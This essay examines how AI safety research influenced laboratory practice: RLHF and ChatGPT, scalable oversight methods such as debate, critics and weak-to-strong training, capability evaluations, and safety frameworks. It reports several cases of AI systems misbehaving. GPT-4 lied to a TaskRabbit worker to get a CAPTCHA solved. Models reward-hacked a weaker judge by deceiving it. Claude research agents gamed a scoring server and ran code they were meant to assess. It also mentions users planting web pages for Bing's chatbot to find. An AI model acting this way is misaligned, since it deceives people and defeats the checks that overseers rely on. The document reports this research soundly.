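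Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4 Powered Bing Chat Still Crazy?* reported confirmation that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. The claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF is probably true, but the evidence for it is weaker. The claim began as a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Habryka made his argument conditional on it, but others have since repeated it as fact.

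Even if it is true, Sydney is a poor test of RLHF. The chatbot could search the web, which put unpredictable text into its prompts, and some users planted pages for it to find. It also often repeated itself. One commenter noted that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not do this, even without RLHF, and concluded that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Microsoft also seems to have been in a hurry. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*, OpenAI had advised against the launch. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the New York Times that such problems were "impossible to discover in the lab", but Fortune showed that a user in India had already found them. Given these circumstances, Microsoft might have done RLHF badly too.

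Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how bad its worst answers are. The commenter called this a "pretty uninformed" guess, but it fits both cases, since text-davinci-003 was only modestly better on ordinary tasks and Sydney's trouble was with its worst answers. If the guess is right, Christiano was roughly correct about the models' quality and Habryka about their commercial value.

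### Would another company have built it?

Christiano said that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thought that Schulman, a reinforcement learning expert who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have done it, or something equally good, for ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman also had safety motives and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

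Habryka also observed that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF programme. Anthropic had one, but many of its people came from OpenAI. Habryka put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument because rivals had longer to act. He said RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano would do more to change his mind.

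DeepMind had its own team, but that team had ties to OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had started the language-model work at OpenAI, led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, a chatbot published in 2022 that used RLHF. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo, a former safety researcher at DeepMind, reports that the company's head, Demis Hassabis, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded after Sparrow that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This supports Habryka both because the head of a leading laboratory thought RLHF was necessary and because he hadn't believed in it until someone from OpenAI's safety team showed him that it worked.

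Researchers with no safety motive also used human feedback, first in translation and dialogue and later in Böhm and colleagues' summariser. Google took another route to useful models with its FLAN project, fine-tuning a language model on a large collection of existing tasks rewritten as instructions. It also built LaMDA, a fluent chatbot, without RLHF.

Given these parallel efforts, someone would very likely have discovered the idea anyway. They are weaker evidence that a company would soon have turned it into a product. OpenAI's summarisation team collected far more human judgments than Böhm and colleagues had, and put much of its effort into managing the people who made them. Companies had little commercial reason to pay for that work until GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a general language model could be worth selling. After that they had a strong reason, because OpenAI's customers wanted a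 model that followed instructions, and competitors' customers would have wanted the same. A delay of a year or two seems more plausible than either no delay or a very long one, but that is a judgment about incentives that nobody can check.

### Ngo's charge against three laboratories

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left the industry. In August 2026 he extended the complaint about RLHF to safety research inside AI companies as a whole. He argued that alignment researchers had helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push towards AGI "under the banner of safety", until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

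Ngo writes that OpenAI's RLHF papers contain little that a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done differently. Amodei led the effort to build GPT-3, arguing in part that safety research needed stronger models. Ngo understands that, within the company, Christiano opposed this argument and Irving supported it. He also remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project because a model able to look things up would be more honest, which persuaded several safety researchers to work on it. ChatGPT was then built with much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

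Few senior people at DeepMind took language models seriously before Irving arrived from OpenAI. He knew how much larger OpenAI's unreleased models were and urged his new colleagues to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led Sparrow, which Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models.

Ngo singles out Anthropic's first paper, which proposed a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. Anthropic presented the paper as work on alignment, but no such general assistant existed at the time, so the researchers had to build one to have something to align. Ngo calls it "ironic to the point of absurdity" to describe that as tackling alignment directly.

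Christiano's claim that RLHF was inevitable is much stronger for him as an individual than for the field as a whole. A safety researcher at any one laboratory could reason that if they didn't build a chatbot, somebody else would, but that other person was usually also a safety researcher. People with safety motives were closely involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems developed in 2022. Each may have been right that their own refusal would have changed little, but if all of them had refused, the history could have been quite different.

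Ngo also criticises the argument from overhangs. Researchers used it to justify faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else, usually the supply of computer chips, would hold AI back later. But AI's success attracted enormous sums for chips and data centres. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. A commenter defended a narrower version of the argument, that starting earlier means reaching each level of capability when fewer chips exist. Progress from that level should then be slower, which gives people more time with nearly dangerous models before truly dangerous ones arrive. The commenter admitted that very impressive demonstrations, of which ChatGPT was one, can undermine this by drawing more money into hardware.

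Ngo's post has errors of its own. To show that RLHF mattered, he quotes OpenAI's finding that a small InstructGPT model beat a much larger GPT-3, and adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. It was plain GPT-3, so the result overstates what RLHF added. A commenter also objected that OpenAI had trained the model to please the same labellers who judged it. Ngo accepted that correcting for this might bring the figure "a long way down", but said his real complaint was that Christiano hadn't discussed the result at all. Ngo also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to delay an important paper on scaling, after a reader pointed out that OpenAI had held it back for about six months.

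### Can alignment and capabilities be separated?

The most substantial reply to Ngo came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and so has an obvious stake in the answer. Marks agreed that he would have made most of Christiano's choices, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse. He wasn't convinced that they had, because Ngo had listed the ways alignment research made AI more valuable but had hardly tried to measure the good it did.

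Marks thought current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, partly because they refrain from it. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they can help with tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. He didn't claim to know how much of this was due to safety research, and Ngo thought most of it was luck.

Marks argued that researchers have to study simple techniques before complicated ones. Suppose a model improves after being trained through debates between AI systems, with people judging the winner. The debates may have helped, or the model may simply have learned from the human judgments, as it would have under RLHF. Researchers can't tell which without results for RLHF alone. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have studied RLHF, but it doesn't explain why they had to make it ready for a commercial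 product.

Marks also thought it "basically inevitable" that progress in alignment would speed up commercialisation, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment. A chatbot that ignores instructions, invents facts or insults its users is both misaligned and hard to sell. Another commenter argued that a company that can't align a model can't release it, and without the income can't develop the next one. Marks compared some safety researchers to engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison, but added that if the safer weapons attracted hundreds of billions of dollars of new investment, the engineers could no longer assume they were helping.

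The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Marks called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and said that he published less of his work than before, partly because some of it would make competitors' models more valuable. Ngo said that he couldn't show that the field's work had done more harm than good, because that would mean evaluating "the kinds of counterfactuals that I don't think we can reliably evaluate". A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic researchers, had praised OpenAI's summarisation paper for measuring how far a model could be optimised for the reward before its answers got worse. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

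Ngo's remaining warning is that people can easily choose the counterfactual that justifies a prestigious and well-paid job, because nobody can check it. This is a fair reason to distrust researchers' accounts of their own impact, but it can't show that a particular account is false. The warning also applies to critics, who can choose the version of history that makes the field look most harmful.

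### Credit and blame

One of Christiano's critics in the 2023 thread argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up dangerous capabilities. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm still had to be weighed against the benefits. He was right that timing matters, because both credit and blame depend on how much later RLHF would otherwise have arrived. Safety researchers deserve little of either if they brought it forward by a month, but a good deal of both if they brought it forward by three years.

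Safety researchers needn't get equal credit and blame for RLHF. Between 2017 and 2020 it was a research project with almost no commercial effect, so a head start in those years could have helped safety while doing little to speed up the AI race. This is the strongest argument for Christiano's early work, but it is also the one his own concession weakens most, because the next steps in safety research turned out to need much larger models. RLHF began to have a substantial commercial effect with InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Christiano had left OpenAI by then, but other safety researchers still worked there.

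Crediting the safety field also doesn't require taking credit away from everyone else. A commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each can truthfully claim credit for the whole company, so their credit adds up to 200%. Similarly, ChatGPT may have needed RLHF, a strong base model and a free website. If so, the people behind each could claim full credit for its success, or be given full blame for the race that followed.

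Two of the arguments made by the field's defenders conflict, however. Alexander credits the movement with RLHF as the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. If so, the safety field helped to start the race that many of its members wanted to prevent. Christiano plays down that harm by saying that imitation would have done nearly as well, which would make RLHF a much smaller achievement than Alexander's list suggests.

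## Has scalable oversight become something laboratories use?

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a company asks a model for a payroll program and gets back a million lines of code. A reviewer can run it on a few payslips and check that the totals look right, but they can't read it all, so they don't know whether it pays everyone correctly or leaves staff records open to intruders. If they approve it anyway, training rewards the model for code that looks right to a hurried reviewer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) also used the example of a million lines of code in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and added that the reviewer couldn't tell whether the model was answering questions about the code honestly.

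### A term with several meanings

In 2016 the problem was mainly a shortage of time. Amodei and colleagues imagined scoring their office-cleaning robot by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. The user could make that judgment, but not for every training example, so the robot would have to learn mostly from signs that were quicker to check, such as visible dirt. They suggested, among other things, training a model on the few careful judgments and using it to predict the rest, which is what RLHF does with its reward model. RLHF is therefore a form of scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, and laboratories have used it for years.

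Later researchers had a harder problem in mind. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Giving reviewers more time doesn't help if they can't follow the work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for methods that help people evaluate a model's output correctly.

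The shortage of time has returned in a new form. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own figures. They argue that the volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

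### How the methods are supposed to work

Iterated amplification builds supervision for a hard task from solutions to easier subproblems. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tested it on algorithmic problems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate their joint answers. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

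Suppose a model can reliably check 100 lines of the payroll program. A reviewer splits 1,000 lines into ten parts, has the model check each one, and combines the ten reports into a verdict. Developers then train the model to reach such a verdict on 1,000 lines in one step. The reviewer can combine ten of the new verdicts to cover 10,000 lines, and after two more rounds the method covers all million lines. This works only if the task splits cleanly, and some faults may appear only when two distant parts of the program interact. A small error in one round can also grow in the next.

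Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, also works in stages, but developers train assistants to help with evaluation. They might first use RLHF to train a model to explain single functions, a task people can judge. Reviewers then use the explanations to compare whole programs, and their choices train the reward model for the harder task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately rests on human judgment.

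Recursive critique assumes that checking an evaluation is easier than making one. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this on 32 graduates with exam questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). Working alone, participants got 66% of the mathematics questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.5% when they critiqued two other people's answers before choosing their own, and to 90.6% when they also had two such critiques to assess. Some of this gain came from pooling more attempts, since a majority vote among five independent answers scored 82%. The researchers then used harder mathematics questions, with answers and critiques written by an AI model. People scored 44% alone and 69% after seeing the model's answers. Seeing its critiques as well raised their score only to 70%, and a further level of critique lowered it to 66%.

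A simpler approach is to train a model as a critic that points out faults. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only in a folder named "/safedir", but the code just checked whether the file's path began with those letters. OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, pointed out that a file in another folder whose name began the same way would also pass. A reviewer who might never have noticed the problem can confirm it in a minute.

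In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, with training that rewards the winner. If one debater claims that a payroll program is secure, the other can point to a faulty line, and the judge needs to examine only that line. The hope is that false claims are easier to attack than to defend, making honesty the winning strategy.

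A mathematical argument supports this hope. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could correctly settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems far too long for the judge to work through alone. But the argument assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Researchers later found that a dishonest debater can build a wrong argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short rebuttal, a problem that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) traces to work by Beth Barnes and Christiano in 2020.

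Other researchers supervise the steps of a model's reasoning. A person, or a reward model trained on people's judgments, scores each line of a proof instead of only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where someone can often check a step separately, which is seldom possible in open-ended work.

AI feedback replaces people's judgments of individual answers with a model's. For Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, people wrote a list of principles, the "constitution". A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. An AI model then picked the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices replaced human comparisons in training for harmlessness. Anthropic describes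 the advantage as giving a model explicit values instead of leaving them implicit in many human choices. The method still included an initial RLHF phase, as Burns and colleagues point out. It saves reviewers' time but gives no assurance that the AI judge is right about work no person can check.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made the most public commitment to the harder problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's researchers produced two of the field's best-known experiments.

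Nobody can yet watch people supervise a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the difference between the two models that survives the poor supervision:

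PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 80% after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, and the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one.

On 22 sets of language tasks, a GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the large model usually recovered only about 10%. That was the task closest to real RLHF, and the researchers concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly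 to superhuman models without further work. They didn't recommend deploying their methods.

The experiment may also be easier than supervising a superhuman model. GPT-4 had been trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, so the weak teacher only had to bring out knowledge GPT-4 already had. A superhuman model won't have been trained on examples of superhuman work.

The team's other experiment was CriticGPT, a model that McAleese and colleagues trained with RLHF to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. The researchers then tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT's own mistakes, and reviewers preferred critiques written by models to human ones in 63% of cases. The human critics were contractors from the group that helped to train ChatGPT, with a median of five years' experience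 in the programming language, and they spent about 50 minutes on each program. With CriticGPT's help, they wrote more thorough critiques than they did alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Even so, CriticGPT found errors in real training data that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the corrected ratings, which would have been expensive, so they assumed that better reviewing would produce a better model. The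 programs were also far shorter than the million lines in the payroll example.

By the time they published, the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team ten months into the team's four-year plan. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic and kept working on the same problem.

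### Does debate help a weaker judge?

In many early debate experiments, the judge answered questions about a short story that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, so the judge may have gained more from the evidence than from the arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) wanted to know whether debate would still help without this advantage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they staged debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of two-answer questions. Three sets relied on a text hidden from the judge. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

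Debate produced more accurate judgments than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers the question without help is a more demanding comparison. Debate helped most judges when a text was hidden from them, though they did better still when they could read it themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage. When the models could choose which side to argue, the one clear benefit of debate was that judges were much better at rejecting a wrong answer than they were after a consultancy. This matters because a training method needs to catch those errors.

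Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found larger gains with newer models. A strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, a measure known as macro-F1. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

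Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to show that this holds generally. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and adding rebuttals did not help. The critic was also free to agree, so the method was more like getting a second opinion than holding a debate.

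Debate may help human judges more than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser made no significant difference. Debate therefore helped to correct mistaken beliefs, but guessing between the two statements would have been right half the time. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

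In all these studies, researchers told finished models to debate. The original proposal was to train models through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

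Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a problem researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its gains. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the model without a critic and the model trained on the correct answers.

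Two points is a small gain, and the experiment covered only mathematics. It also worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers now think that training through debate will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

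### Nine Claude agents and a production model

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better weak-to-strong training methods. The training task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion, so both were tiny by current standards. Two of the team, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on OpenAI's original study.

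Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The Claude agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results with one another. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

The contest wasn't quite even, because the agents were free to invent new methods while the people were adjusting known ones. The agents could also send their predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, which in effect let them practise on the test. Some of them cheated. An agent could learn the correct answer to a question by changing its own answer and seeing whether its score went up or down. On programming tasks, agents ran the code they were meant to assess. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Automated Alignment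 Researchers* (2026), that it had detected and disqualified such entries.

Trying the methods on new tasks was a fairer test. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, where it still did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. Another of the agents' leading methods recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming results worse.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic's announcement called this the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated the description. But according to the full study, the method tried on Sonnet 4 was one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the laboratory, not the one that had recovered 97%.

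The method they tried estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, then corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences. On Anthropic's production data, those preferences were too slight to correct the labels much. The researchers suspected, perhaps rightly, that they had measured the preferences too crudely. They also acknowledged that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. In a follow-up that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used similar agents to reduce ten measured faults, such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic still listed work on production-grade models as a future plan.

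### What laboratories use in 2025 and 2026

AI feedback is the scalable oversight method with the clearest record of use. Elasky and colleagues report that, for work a program can't check, such as creative writing, developers rely heavily on expert labels, ratings by AI models, or both. They cite 2025 reports from two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team. Experts may also help write a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge uses to mark each answer. People then mainly choose the criteria and no longer have to assess every answer. Kenton and colleagues wrote in a 2026 paper that AI feedback has "the potential to become a dominant paradigm", which suggests that at least some people at Google DeepMind don't think it is dominant yet.

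Laboratories use AI critics to some extent. OpenAI developed CriticGPT with its regular contractors and real ChatGPT data, and said when it published the work that it was starting to bring similar critics into its labelling process. AI models also review code inside the companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. AI therefore helps to supervise AI every day, but staff use it this way because there is too much to read, and there may still be no person who understands the code.

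Debate and amplification are still research techniques. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that scalable oversight had "largely been discussed in theoretical, rather than practical, terms". A laboratory could be using them in secret, since companies publish little about how they train their models. Even the 2026 debate paper used a private algorithm and a private set of problems. But the paper presents its result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking in AI feedback, which would be odd if Google already depended on such training.

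### Has RLHF had a successor?

A sceptic can say that the promised successor never came. Safety researchers proposed amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling in 2018 as ways to supervise systems whose work people can't judge. Eight years later, there is no public evidence that laboratories train their main products with any of them in full. Burns and colleagues said in 2023 that aligning superhuman models would take "qualitatively new techniques". The best results since come from small models or from tasks with known answers.

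Defenders can reply that AI feedback is a simpler successor to the elaborate schemes of 2018. It uses AI to help supervise AI, researchers at a safety-minded company developed it early on, and other developers now use it. The experiments also give some support to simple methods, so the 2018 schemes may have been more complex than necessary. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique worked as well as a full debate. In the self-critiquing study, further levels of critique added little when people judged a model's mathematics, although they did help when people judged each other's.

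The disagreement is partly about what the help is for. McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which makes a human judge more accurate, from methods by which a model corrects itself, and they put Constitutional AI in the second group. AI feedback replaces the human judge for most decisions, which addresses the 2016 problem of too little time but not the later problem of work beyond the judge's ability. In the mathematics experiment, a model surpassed its AI judge and learned to deceive it. The evidence so far supports the defenders on the problem of time, which is the easier one, and the sceptics on the problem of ability.

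Safety researchers can claim a good deal of credit for developing AI feedback and bringing it into a laboratory. But companies might eventually have adopted it without them, because any company paying thousands of people to compare answers had a reason to try a cheaper judge. Debate could spread for a similar commercial reason. When there are no correct answers to check against, a developer can't see when a model's answers stop getting better and only become more convincing to its judge. A method that delays that point would be worth paying for even to a company with no interest in superintelligence.

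## Which other laboratory practices came from safety research?

RLHF and AI feedback make chatbots better products, so companies had commercial reasons to develop them. Frontier laboratories also have practices that earn them much less. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer is unlikely to attract customers, and a company that promises to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready may lose sales. Commercial pressure explains these practices less well, so safety researchers have a stronger claim to have influenced them.

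### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, after he left OpenAI. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led a team there called ARC Evals. The team wanted to know whether a model could earn money and rent servers to run copies of itself, because people might then be unable to switch it off. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". By then the team had become a separate nonprofit, METR.

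OpenAI let ARC Evals test early versions of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They tested whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could make more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing a language model on a new server.

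GPT-4 performed poorly when ARC Evals tested whether it could replicate itself. People mostly remember a smaller episode from the test, when GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. This was one step in one task, so it is evidence that the model could produce a convenient lie, but not that it could escape. The test was also limited because ARC Evals couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have access to the version that OpenAI released, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

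ARC Evals did only part of the testing. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, fairness, and trust and safety (the industry's name for policing online abuse). The weapons experts could do their tests without a theory of superintelligence. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research.

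Two months later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out a general approach to this kind of testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The 21 researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes. They distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, and listed nine dangerous abilities, including hacking, deception, manipulation and spreading copies of itself. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They presented the tests as an extension of existing ones for bias and toxicity, and wanted the results to influence decisions about training, release and security.

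Laboratories soon adopted the tests, and governments followed. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes OpenAI's own replication tests, in which the model failed all 100 trials, and its use of machine-learning tasks from METR. The *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* lists ARC Evals and the security firm Trail of Bits among the first partners of the British government's taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the extreme-risks paper while at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer.

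Ilott and Leung describe three of the AI Security Institute's testing methods in *Our First Year*. Automated benchmarks quickly assess a model using hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat probe the model in depth. Uplift studies, like drug trials, measure an effect, in this case whether novices with access to AI get further with a potentially harmful task. The institute doesn't certify models as safe, and it withholds some results because they are sensitive. It had tested 16 models after a year and, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, more than 30 after two.

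The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI model versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements that month. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had similar arrangements dating from 2024.

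Safety researchers have a very strong claim to have originated the tests for autonomy. They thought of them, made them work and persuaded OpenAI to allow them, and it is hard to name anyone else who was about to do so. Their claim to the tests for hacking and weapons is weaker, because intelligence and defence agencies would have wanted to know whether a chatbot could break into a network, whatever anyone believed about superintelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre about its harder simulated networks, including the one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Safety researchers probably made government testing start sooner, and many of the people who do it came from their field.

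### Safety frameworks

Testing does little good if nobody has decided what to do about a bad result. METR, then called ARC Evals, explored standards that companies might adopt voluntarily. Under one version, a company whose model could replicate itself would have to protect it against theft, monitor it closely and have good reason to think it wouldn't deceive people. In September 2023 METR set out the components of what it called responsible scaling policies, a week after Anthropic published the first one.

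A company writing one of these policies first names an ability it considers dangerous, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then chooses tests that should give warning before a model gains that ability, and decides in advance which safeguards a model with the ability would need, such as filters that block weapons questions and better protection against theft of the weights. The company repeats the tests as its models improve. If a model has the ability, or the company can't rule that out, the safeguards must be in place before release. Anthropic borrowed its system of levels, and their name, from the biosafety levels that biologists use when they handle dangerous germs.

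OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The policies have affected products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI took comparable steps for ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had shown that its model was over the threshold, but both felt unable to rule it out.

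Lawmakers have made some of these practices compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can comply by following a July 2025 code of practice, which calls for a written safety framework with risk levels defined in advance. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

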